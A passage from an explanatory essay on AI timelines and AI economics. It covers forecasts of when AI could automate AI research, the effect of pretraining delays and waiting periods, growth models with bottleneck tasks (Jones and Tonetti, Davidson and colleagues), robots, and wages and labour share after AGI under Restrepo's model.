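| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

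Most of these dates do not require progress to accelerate further, because progress at the recent rate would reach the milestone by the end of 2027. The forecast therefore depends less on self-sustaining acceleration than its references to an intelligence explosion suggest. A feedback loop with a strength of 0.41, well below the threshold, would be enough for a 1.7-fold speed-up. The forecast that AI will soon afterwards beat experts at everything depends much more on the loop getting stronger.

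The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks, because several of them rely on recent evidence from Anthropic. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. At 1.3-fold, AI's contribution would be about 1.2-fold, which Lifland and colleagues also assumed for May in one version of their model, so there would be little sign that the effect had grown over the summer. Their model gave a later date when they matched it to both 1.2-fold in May and 1.7-fold in November than when they matched it to November alone.

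In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the group's earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. Yet METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI is five months ahead of that scenario. Either AI's help with research has grown faster than its other effects, or the estimate is too high.

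Physical shortages barely affect a forecast this short, because companies have already ordered most of the chips and arranged much of the finance they will use in 2027. If the superhuman researcher has not arrived by 2028, slower growth in compute will matter more each year, and the forecast date could become later by much more than the time already lost. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves expected growth in training compute and human labour to slow.

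### Why other forecasters expect decades

The Forecasting Research Institute published far later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The dates would be later if they included the probability respondents gave to it happening after 2100 or never.

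Some of the gap with the AI Futures Project comes from different definitions. A superhuman AI researcher has to master only one occupation, while the panel's milestone requires AI to surpass professionals in every occupation. If AI had a 99 per cent chance of surpassing professionals in each of 100 occupations by some date, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of surpassing them in all 100. Real occupations share many skills, so the true effect is smaller.

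But different definitions cannot explain a gap of two decades. Beating top experts at virtually all tasks is at least as hard as beating the 90th percentile, leaving aside the few occupations that are hardest to automate. The AI Futures Project thinks AI may meet the top-expert standard before 2028. The two groups must therefore disagree about facts, above all about whether AI researchers can quickly supply the data, judgement and algorithms that other occupations need. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic, so some members may since have brought their dates forward.

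In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, argued that software progress depends on growing compute and that the abilities AI still lacks will require much more compute. The AI Futures Project disagrees, and the experiments that Ho and Whitfill propose could help settle this factual dispute. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, puts more weight on how slowly people and institutions adopt new technology, which would delay AI's economic effects by decades even if a laboratory automated its own research much sooner. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

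### What six weeks of pretraining is worth

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

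The delay is so short because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Staff and AI agents can keep improving algorithms with the models they already have, and can experiment on the chips reserved for the run until it starts. The run then benefits from six more weeks of progress.

A simple calculation with round numbers gives a similar result. Suppose the run would have taken 90 days, algorithms improve threefold a year and Anthropic's chips grow 2.6-fold a year. Over a six-week delay, these gains multiply effective compute by about 1.27, so the run takes 71 days and finishes 23 days late instead of 42. If the new model would have made research 10 per cent faster, Anthropic loses a tenth of those 23 days, or a little over two days of research.

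The answer depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure. If the model doubled the speed of research, the same delay would set progress back by 23 days. If a dangerous ability could appear only in the new model, it would arrive the full 23 days late, and if Anthropic also stopped its research and added no chips, it would arrive all six weeks late. People who think large training runs are the scarce input should therefore expect a longer delay than Lifland does, but a single postponement would still add weeks rather than years.

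A delay has a larger effect if it is repeated with every model. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day version throughout, it would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

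Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to look further ahead. They found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. Each wait slows the research that leads to the next AI model, so the delays add up over several generations. The total delay remains modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

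### The date of AGI and the speed afterwards

A shortage that delays AGI can either slow or speed up what follows, depending mostly on whether AGI can supply the scarce input itself. AGI can immediately do the work of scarce human researchers, but it needs time to build a chip factory.

| Scarce input | Effect on the date of AGI | Effect on speed after AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | years later if growth slows well before AGI | slower, because research still needs experiments |
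| Money | later, mostly after 2027 | faster if AGI earns enough to pay for more chips |
| Data on ordinary jobs | later, though AI may automate AI research much sooner | smaller jump, because AI research sped up earlier |
| A missing idea | unpredictable | faster, because chips accumulate during the search |
| Research labour | later | faster, because AGI supplies the labour |

Two forecasters who agree on when AGI will arrive can therefore disagree widely about the years that follow. Suppose both expect AGI three years later than the current trend suggests, one because chip production stalls and the other because researchers still need an idea. If the missing idea causes the delay and the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, AGI will have about 18 times as many chips to run on as it would have had without the delay. If a stall in chip production causes it, AGI will start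 with few more chips than existed before the stall, and its use can expand only as factories build more.

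## Economic growth when some tasks stay slow

Even with plenty of chips to run AGI, a shortage of electricians, nurses and builders could still hold back much of the economy. Suppose a product takes one unit of computing work and one unit of human work, and each costs $50. If AI cuts the cost of the computing work tenfold, the product costs $55, and human work makes up 91 per cent of that. Another tenfold cut saves only $4.50, and later cuts save even less, because the human work still costs $50. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

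The product in this example needs its two inputs in fixed proportions, so the elasticity of substitution (σ) is zero. At any σ below 1, the same thing happens more gradually. Computers are a real example. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in American business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 per cent. The share fell overall even though the number of transistors on a chip grew enormously over the same decades and businesses bought far more computing power.

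Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in a model they circulated in 2017. They assumed that people and machines each have constant productivity at every task, and that machines take over tasks at a given rate. In the model, slow tasks can hold growth back for a long time. But growth can become explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising, if AI takes over all the work of making goods and finding ideas.

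In Jones and Tonetti's example of unlimited software, the economy becomes only about 2 per cent richer at σ = 0.5. They also consider a much larger case, in which AI does all cognitive work with unlimited productivity, and assume that this work accounts for a third of GDP. The economy then becomes 18 per cent richer at σ = 0.3, 50 per cent richer at σ = 0.5 and about 3.4 times as rich at σ = 0.75. At ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year, an 18 per cent gain takes a little over eight years.

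The 18 per cent gain is too low as a forecast of what AGI would do, because the calculation makes AI labour free but holds everything else fixed. Displaced office workers could move into physical work. If that doubled the labour available for physical tasks, and the newcomers were as productive as existing workers, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 48 per cent. AGI would also do research, which could improve the tools for physical work, and the calculation leaves this out.

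A higher σ gives a much larger estimate of growth. *Comment on Barnett 2025* discusses an estimate by Matthew Barnett in which AI multiplies the remote workforce by a thousand and about 34 per cent of tasks can be done remotely. Output rises 300-fold if σ is 10, and 1.5-fold to 3-fold if σ is 0.5. Barnett drew on the shift to home working during the pandemic for the optimistic value. But most people who went home in 2020 kept doing the same job, so their experience mainly shows that some jobs can be done from home. It is poor evidence that more remote work, such as accounting, can make up for a shortage of in-person work, such as plumbing.

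### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti looked for evidence in the history of automation. In their model, output Y depends on many tasks, and either machines or people can do each one:

$$Y = Z\left(\int_0^1 Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}, \qquad Y_i = k_iK_i + \ell_iL_i$$

Here $Y_i$ is the output of task i, $K_i$ and $L_i$ are the capital and labour that firms use for it, and $k_i$ and $\ell_i$ are the productivities of that capital and labour. Z covers everything else that affects productivity. Machines can fully replace people within a task, but it is hard to substitute one task for another, and Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. A review of many studies found an average elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour, while two recent studies found 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat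 such estimates as upper limits on σ, because firms can also replace labour by giving more tasks to machines.

A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a person. At that moment the firm saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than a person would have. Productivity growth, the part that extra labour and capital do not explain, is therefore

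$$g = b + s_K(g_k - g_\ell)$$

where b is the growth from people getting better at their tasks and from other sources, $s_K$ is capital's share of income, and the bracket is the yearly lead of machines over people. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the figures are roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, in per cent a year. People have hardly improved at individual tasks. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better today's graduate would be than a 1950 graduate at inverting a matrix without a computer, and guess not much.

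They also calculate that private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth if machines had kept improving but had never taken over another task after 1950. Machines would have become much better at the tasks they already did, but those tasks would have made up a shrinking share of the economy's costs, and people would have done everything else at about the same speed as before.

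These results require an estimate of how many tasks machines did in each decade, and no statistical office collects that data. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list tasks that each industry needed in 1950 and still needs, then estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By these estimates, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

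In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called this use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their own results. If the true rate of automation was half the estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the data no longer show that automation drove most growth. The published ChatGPT instructions for the car industry also refer to the fraction of farms that had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the work on agriculture.

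### Two futures from the same model

To study future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Society spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. They run the model twice, once with the past pace of American business as a whole and once with the computer industry's pace everywhere.

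| | History continues | Everything improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly lead of machines over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | about 4% |
| Economic growth | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060 |

In the slow version, the economy in 2060 is as large as steady 2 per cent growth would have made it by about 2066. In the fast version, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030. "Infinite income" means only that the equations break down, and some limit that the model leaves out would take effect before income became infinite.

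The fast version also depends on machines eventually taking over every task. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slow version, reserving those tasks for people makes no visible difference for 75 years, so someone using it to forecast growth to 2050 doesn't need to decide whether machines will ever do every task.

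Strictly speaking, the date of 2060 can no longer be met, because the fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent, roughly twice the long-run American rate. If the whole economy instead started in 2027 to improve like the computer industry, the same path would end in the late 2060s.

The estimates have changed with each version. In January, Jones and Tonetti put income 19 per cent above trend in 2060, rather than 13. In slides from May 2026, Jones shows growth reaching 13 per cent in the fast case, up from just under 10 in the March draft. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who seems to have used an even newer version, puts the 13 per cent growth in 2040 and gives σ as 0.2. The gap between the slow and fast cases is far larger than any of these revisions.

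Whether growth explodes in this model depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. They relate it to things they can measure:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{g_\ell + \dfrac{x}{1-\sigma}}{g_Y}$$

Here $g_\ell$ is the rate at which people improve, x is the share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, and $g_Y$ is initial economic growth, about 3 per cent including population growth. With x at 1.7 per cent, Φ is close to 1, and the full calibration gives 0.95. With x at the computer industry's rate, Φ is about 2. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, but if Φ is below 1, income per person eventually grows at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth.

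With population growing 1 per cent a year, that formula gives long-run growth of 19 per cent at Φ = 0.95 and 9 per cent at Φ = 0.9. So even the version in which historical trends continue eventually leads to extraordinary growth, though it takes a very long time. If ChatGPT overestimated the rate of automation by a factor of two, Φ is about 0.57 and long-run growth is 1.3 per cent, lower than today's. The model is fairly informative about the next few decades if AI resembles earlier automation, but provides very little information about the distant future.

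Many economists expect modest effects for now, and Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reads Jones's essay as sharing that view. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 points. Over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate would make the economy at most about 1 per cent richer, and theirs would make it about 7 per cent richer. The 1.4 per cent gain that the executives expect at their firms over three years falls in between, at just under half a point a year.

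Even so, Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also points out that American income per person kept growing about 2 per cent a year as electricity, semiconductors and the internet arrived. One possible explanation is that growth would have slowed without a great invention every few decades.

### Feedback between fields of research

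Davidson and colleagues reach a far more dramatic result by modeling separate technologies for different fields of research. Better software helps researchers design chips, and better chips help them write software. Higher output also pays for more research in every field. A feedback loop too weak to accelerate by itself can then be part of a larger one that does.

Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software leads to a further 0.6 per cent improvement in software, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That is close to the figure Cunningham and colleagues calculated for AI research. The gains shrink with each round (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 and so on) and add up to 2.5 per cent. Now suppose each 1 per cent improvement in software also improves chips by 0.5 per cent, so chips get 1.25 per cent better. If each 1 per cent improvement in chips leads to a further 0.3 per cent improvement in chips,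 this grows to about 1.8 per cent. If each 1 per cent improvement in chips also improves software by 0.6 per cent, software gains another 1.07 per cent.

That is more than the original 1 per cent, so the next trip round the loop is larger still. With a and d for the feedback of software and chips on themselves, b for the effect of software on chips and c for the effect of chips on software, growth explodes when

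$$bc > (1-a)(1-d)$$

In the example, 0.30 is greater than 0.28. Davidson and colleagues derive a general condition for a network of research fields, in which growth becomes explosive if technological and economic feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research.

In their simple simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. With settings based on trends in AI progress, growth in the model becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years. The 5 per cent matters because it helps complete the larger feedback loop.

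A condition of this kind shows whether growth explodes, but not how soon. A better training method can spread through a laboratory in weeks, while a better chip design takes effect only with the next generation of chips. Higher profits add computing power only after investors, builders and power companies act. If the loop barely passes the threshold, and needs its slow parts to do so, the acceleration could take decades to become noticeable.

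GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, follows this economic loop in more detail. Investment in computing power lets AI take over more tasks, the automation raises output, and part of the extra output is invested in more computing power. Jones and Tonetti count Epoch AI's work among the research that finds explosive growth possible. But GATE's adjustment costs prevent a country in the model from turning a year's income into data centres as soon as they become worth building.

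### Why the two papers disagree

Both papers include complementary tasks, feedback from research and a threshold beyond which growth explodes. They differ in these assumptions:

| | Jones and Tonetti | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tasks | central to the model, with σ at 0.3 | do not overturn the result if automation is fast enough |
| Speed of automation | 1.7% or about 4% of remaining human tasks a year at first | all software research, and 5% elsewhere |
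| Research | one stock of ideas for the whole economy | separate fields that help one another |

The speed of automation matters most for growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people whose tasks are automated move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets more labour. If capital's share of income stays steady, output per person can then grow at x/(1 − σ) a year, plus whatever people gain by getting better at their work, which the table leaves out.

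| Remaining human tasks automated each year | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 2.4% | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| 4% | 5.7% | 8% | 13% |
| 20% | 29% | 40% | 67% |

The top left figure is very close to what American business achieved. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.7 multiplies growth by 2.3, while speeding up automation from 1.7 to 20 per cent a year multiplies it by almost 12. A forecast of explosive growth therefore depends mainly on the assumption that machines will soon take over people's remaining tasks about ten times as fast as before, and less on the value of σ, which economists argue about a great deal.

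By Jones and Tonetti's count, people still do about 19 per cent of tasks. That share would fall to 1 per cent in about 170 years at the historical pace of automation, or in 74 years at the computer industry's pace. Automation speeds up over time in both simulations. To reach 1 per cent in six years, firms would have to automate about 39 per cent of the remaining tasks every year.

AGI would probably bring a jump of that kind for cognitive tasks, since by definition it can do essentially all of them. This is the best reason to doubt that the slow simulation describes a world with AGI. The simulation is fitted to data on machines that each did one kind of work, and most of its industry data end in 2017, before language models mattered. It is more useful as a forecast for a world without AGI.

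In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) makes a similar complaint about the January draft, whose components would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. In the model, research improves all tasks at once, but in practice companies would aim their research at whichever task was limiting them. The model also treats AI research like any other research, so AI cannot improve itself faster than ideas in general improve. Coey suggests adding digital workers to the model, since their numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce.

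Companies have always had an incentive to aim research at bottlenecks, which weakens the objection that such research will speed up growth. A firm that could have automated house wiring in 1980 would have made a fortune, yet growth stayed at about 2 per cent despite such incentives and the research they encouraged. AI would have to make this research more likely to succeed, as well as more rewarding. Digital workers are a stronger objection, since Jones and Tonetti attribute slow growth to the tasks still done by human workers, who improve slowly. However, digital workers would still need chips and could not do manual work.

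Physical capital is another difference between software and the rest of the economy. Once AI can do software research, it needs computing power but no new roads, ships or steelworks. Output of most goods depends on buildings and machines, which take a share of each year's income to produce. The capital stock grows at

$$g_K = \frac{i}{K/Y} - \delta$$

where i is the share of output that a country invests, K/Y is the ratio of its capital to its yearly output, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Jones and Tonetti use 20 per cent for i, start K/Y at 2.5 and set δ at 5 per cent, so capital grows 3 per cent a year. A country that invested half its output would reach 15 per cent. Even one that invested everything and consumed nothing would reach only 35 per cent.

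Growth of 30 per cent a year therefore requires far more output from each building and machine, which may be possible. A factory that runs one eight-hour shift a day could produce three times as much if robots ran it around the clock. If output from existing capital tripled in this way, investing 20 per cent of output would make capital grow 19 per cent a year, and investing a third would make it grow 35 per cent. But the tripling comes from using existing buildings for longer hours, which a country can do only once.

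So a singularity in the software simulation and an explosion in ordinary income could be many years apart. Software would reach explosive growth first because it needs the fewest new buildings. The rest of the economy would have to wait for factories, unless better software made them much faster to build.

### Software releases and drug trials

Programming is one of the few fields where researchers can already observe a slow task holding back a fast one. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

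| Measure of output | Level with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8× |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Software releases | 1.3× |

The effect is smaller for measures closer to a finished product. Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers say they can do in minutes what used to take a day. Releases can still rise far less than coding speed, because somebody has to review the code, decide what is worth building and get it ready for users.

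Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI's output and the human work that follows it is 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. As a rough check, suppose that writing code accounts for half the cost of releasing software. At σ = 0.25, making that half free would raise releases by 26 per cent. This is close to the measured 30 per cent, but partly by luck, since newer agents also help with some later steps.

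More releases did not lead to more use either. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have only so much time to try new ones. We can't tell which from these data.

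This is the best direct evidence for weak links, but it does not show how long they last. The study covers tools that developers used between 2022 and 2026, and agents that can review code well would weaken the bottleneck it measures. It also leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use, which does not have to attract customers. Developers choose when to adopt AI, so some of the increase may come from people who were about to start a busy project, although Demirer and colleagues checked for this in several ways.

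In medicine, clinical trials are a slow task that better AI cannot easily remove, because a trial that follows patients for a year takes at least a year, however quickly researchers found the drug. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug it found with AI to treat lung scarring. The company reported in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* that the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

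Suppose it takes five years to find a drug and prepare it for testing, and eight years to test it in people. If AI cuts the first part to six months, the whole process still takes eight and a half years instead of 13. The number of new drugs could rise by a much larger proportion, because many trials can run at once, but that would take more patients, doctors and money. AI could also pick drugs that are less likely to fail in trials. The first benefits would still take more than eight years to arrive, a delay that matters a great deal to a forecast for 2035 but hardly at all to one for 2060.

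### Robots and physical work

Getting past the human limit on most physical tasks requires robots that can do them. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to beat human productivity by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires, and predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. If σ is 0.3, growth that fast requires machines to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, 12 times the historical rate.

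According to Bayesian Investor, σ, the elasticity of substitution between human tasks and the rest, stops mattering once people no longer do the slow tasks. This holds in Jones and Tonetti's model, where output explodes once machines do everything. The main remaining disagreement is when capable robots will arrive. Bayesian Investor thinks the software mostly needs more data and computing power, and that the other obstacles are ordinary hardware engineering. But the argument also relies on METR's time horizons, which measure success at computer tasks. A longer horizon in programming is weak evidence that a robot can find a leaking pipe behind a wall.

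Jones offers self-driving cars as a warning. Robot cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in 2005, but more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving. Cars drive on marked roads under published rules, so driving is simpler to automate than an electrician's job. But the designers of those early cars had nothing like today's general-purpose models, so robots may not need another 20 years for the next step.

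Roboticists have long noticed that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and the reverse, which is known as Moravec's paradox. Millions of years of evolution shaped how people walk, see and handle objects, but did very little to shape how they do algebra. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, expresses the paradox as a difference in the compute needed to replace human work. In his example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of cognitive work. If compute grows about 22 per cent a year, AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92.

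Both of those assumptions are doubtful. Bara cites estimates that physical work needs between a hundred and ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, and his example uses the top of that range. The world's stock of AI computing power has lately grown 2.6-fold a year, not the assumed 22 per cent. The table shows how many years physical work would lag behind cognitive work. The middle column of results uses 1.6-fold growth, the rate if AI spending grew only as fast as the economy.

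| Compute for physical work, relative to cognitive work | 22% a year | 1.6× a year | 2.6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 23 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 10 million times | 81 years | 34 years | 17 years |

Better algorithms would shorten all of these delays. Compute may not be the scarce input for robots, which also need data on physical work, durable hands and cheap motors. Even so, the assumption made about chips and money affects both the date of AGI and how long physical work holds back the economy afterwards.

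Once a capable robot exists, building enough of them will still take years. Suppose factories make 100,000 general-purpose robots in the first year and double their output every year. After about nine years they will have made 50 million, nearly one for every three American workers. If each robot works three shifts, about 17 million could do the work of 50 million people, and factories would have built that many after seven and a half years. Robots that arrived in 2030 could therefore transform physical work by the late 2030s, so Bayesian Investor's forecast for 2040 is possible but leaves almost no room for delay.

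The doubling time could shorten if robots do the work in robot factories, because each new robot would help to make the next ones, as AI researchers help to improve AI. A shortage of motors, metals or electricity would slow this loop, just as a shortage of chips slows the AI research loop. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the bottlenecks after 2030, when human labour mostly no longer is. By then, an economy could be growing far faster than any has before but still be limited by how quickly power stations can be built.

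## Wages, profits and the owners of scarce inputs

Shortages affect who receives the income from growth as well as how fast the economy grows. Jones notes that bottlenecks are the source of scarcity and so earn high returns. Scarce electricians earn high wages, for example, and the owners of scarce power stations earn high profits.

### Why the scarce input takes a growing share

In the CES production function, if firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output, the incomes of the two inputs stand in the ratio

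$$\frac{s_X}{s_Z} = \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{X}{Z}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

where $s_X$ and $s_Z$ are their shares of income. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so an input that becomes plentiful loses income share even though the economy uses more of it. Suppose X and Z each earn half of all income and X then grows tenfold. At σ = 0.5, X's share drops to 9 per cent, because its price falls faster than its quantity rises. At σ = 2 its share grows to 76 per cent.

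Computers follow the first pattern. Jones and Tonetti found that computers' share of American business income fell from 4.3 to 3.0 per cent, a surprisingly small fall given how much computing power has grown. If computing power had grown only a hundredfold relative to other inputs since 2000, a fixed σ of 0.3 would have cut the share to about a ten-thousandth of one per cent. With the same growth, the actual fall implies a σ of about 0.92. The share probably fell so little because firms kept giving computers new tasks, which offset most of the effect of falling prices.

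A scarcity rent is the income an owner earns from an input, beyond the cost of supplying it, because the input is scarce. How long it lasts depends on how quickly others can supply the same thing.

| Scarce input | Who gains | What ends the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Human work | people with skills AI lacks | AI learns the work, or more people train for it |
| Chips and memory | manufacturers and chip designers | new factories or rival designs |
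| Energy | owners of power plants and grid connections | new plants and lines |
| Land and minerals | their owners | technology that needs less of them |

Rents on land could last longest, since AI will not create more of it, as Conversable Economist points out.

Scarce workers do not always gain, however. Jones expects lower wages where AI takes over every task in a job, as it might for Uber drivers. Radiologists have done better. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more of them, on higher pay, which Jones attributes to their doing more than reading scans. The number of workers needed also depends on demand. Suppose AI does three-quarters of a radiologist's work on each patient, and each patient therefore costs a quarter as much. Hospitals will then need more radiologists only if they treat more than four times as many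 patients. If they treat twice as many, they will need half as many radiologists, even though radiologists still receive nearly all the money spent on each patient.

### Restrepo's economy after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council for Anthropic, asks what happens once no human skill is a bottleneck. He defines AGI broadly, as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute. That includes physical work, which computers do by controlling machines.

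Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can keep growing only if bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, also keeps expanding or becoming more valuable. Supplementary work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, can stay at its present level without limiting growth.

If compute keeps growing, AI eventually works on every bottleneck task, though people may still do some of the work alongside it. If only people did a bottleneck task, the amount of it done would stay fixed while everything else multiplied, so it would eventually be worth using compute on it too. This holds even though the theory of trade, in which two countries gain by specialising, seems to suggest leaving some tasks to people alone.

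A small example shows how this affects wages. Each unit of output takes one unit of planning and one of building, and 100 workers can each do one unit of either. Compute can also do the planning, using one unit of compute for each unit of planning. Once AGI arrives, compute can do the building too, using three units of compute for each unit of building.

| | Output | Wage per worker | Labour share |
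|---|---|---|---|
| No compute | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 4,000 units of compute that can only plan | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| 4,000 units of compute that can do both | 1,075 | 0.75 | 7% |
| 40,000 units of compute that can do both | 10,075 | 0.75 | 0.7% |

The labour share is the part of national income paid for work. In the second row, building is the bottleneck and most compute is idle, so workers receive all the income. In the third row, a unit of output takes four units of compute, and a worker who builds saves three of them. The worker therefore adds and earns three-quarters of a unit of output, however large the economy becomes.

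When all work is bottleneck work, Restrepo's general result is

$$Y = A(Q + H)$$

Before AGI, people and compute make each other more productive. Afterwards their contributions to output add up, and the labour share is H/(Q + H), where Q is the total stock of compute and H is the compute it would take to replace all workers. This share approaches zero as Q grows. People who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute, since otherwise firms would automate that work too.

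Even so, total wages are at least as high as in an economy without any AI. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If they could earn more there than outside, a competitive economy would already have them working that way.

The path to this outcome depends on the bottleneck. If algorithms are scarce, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it, and wages can rise and fall sharply. In the example, they double from 0.5 to 1 and then drop to 0.75 when AI learns to build. If compute is scarce, automation is gradual. If AI had been able to build from the start and compute had arrived slowly, the wage would have risen from 0.5 to 0.75 without reaching 1.

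Wages can also keep growing if AI does science. In Restrepo's extended model, better technology raises the value of both human work and compute. Technology and wages grow at 1/β times the growth rate of compute, where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 3 and compute grows 30 per cent a year, wages would grow 10 per cent a year and output 40 per cent. Labour's share of income would still fall towards zero, because output would grow faster than wages.

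### When compute could match human work

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. If replacing a person takes that much compute, then H, the compute needed to replace 8 billion people, is between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷ operations per second.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised 2025) estimates that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could perform about 10²² operations per second, enough to run about 10 million virtual researchers at 10¹⁵ each. This capacity was doubling every ten months. The last column of the table assumes that it grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, the rate if AI spending can grow only as fast as the economy.

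| Operations per second to replace one person | Total for 8 billion people | Year compute matches it, doubling every ten months | Year at 1.6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 2036 | 2045 |
| 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10²⁷ | 2042 | 2055 |

In the year compute matches human work, the labour share can be at most 50 per cent. Labour has received about 65 per cent of income in American private business since 1950. At the faster pace, the limit would fall to that level about nine months before the match and to 10 per cent less than three years after it. At Restrepo's long-run figure for total compute, 10⁵⁴ operations per second, labour would receive less than a trillionth of a trillionth of all income.

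These dates assume that AGI exists by then and is as efficient as a brain. If replacing a person takes ten times as much compute, or a tenth as much, the dates in the faster case move by almost three years. The calculation also counts children and retired people. The limit is still above 99.9 per cent, so it is no guide to current wages.

### Does the result survive?

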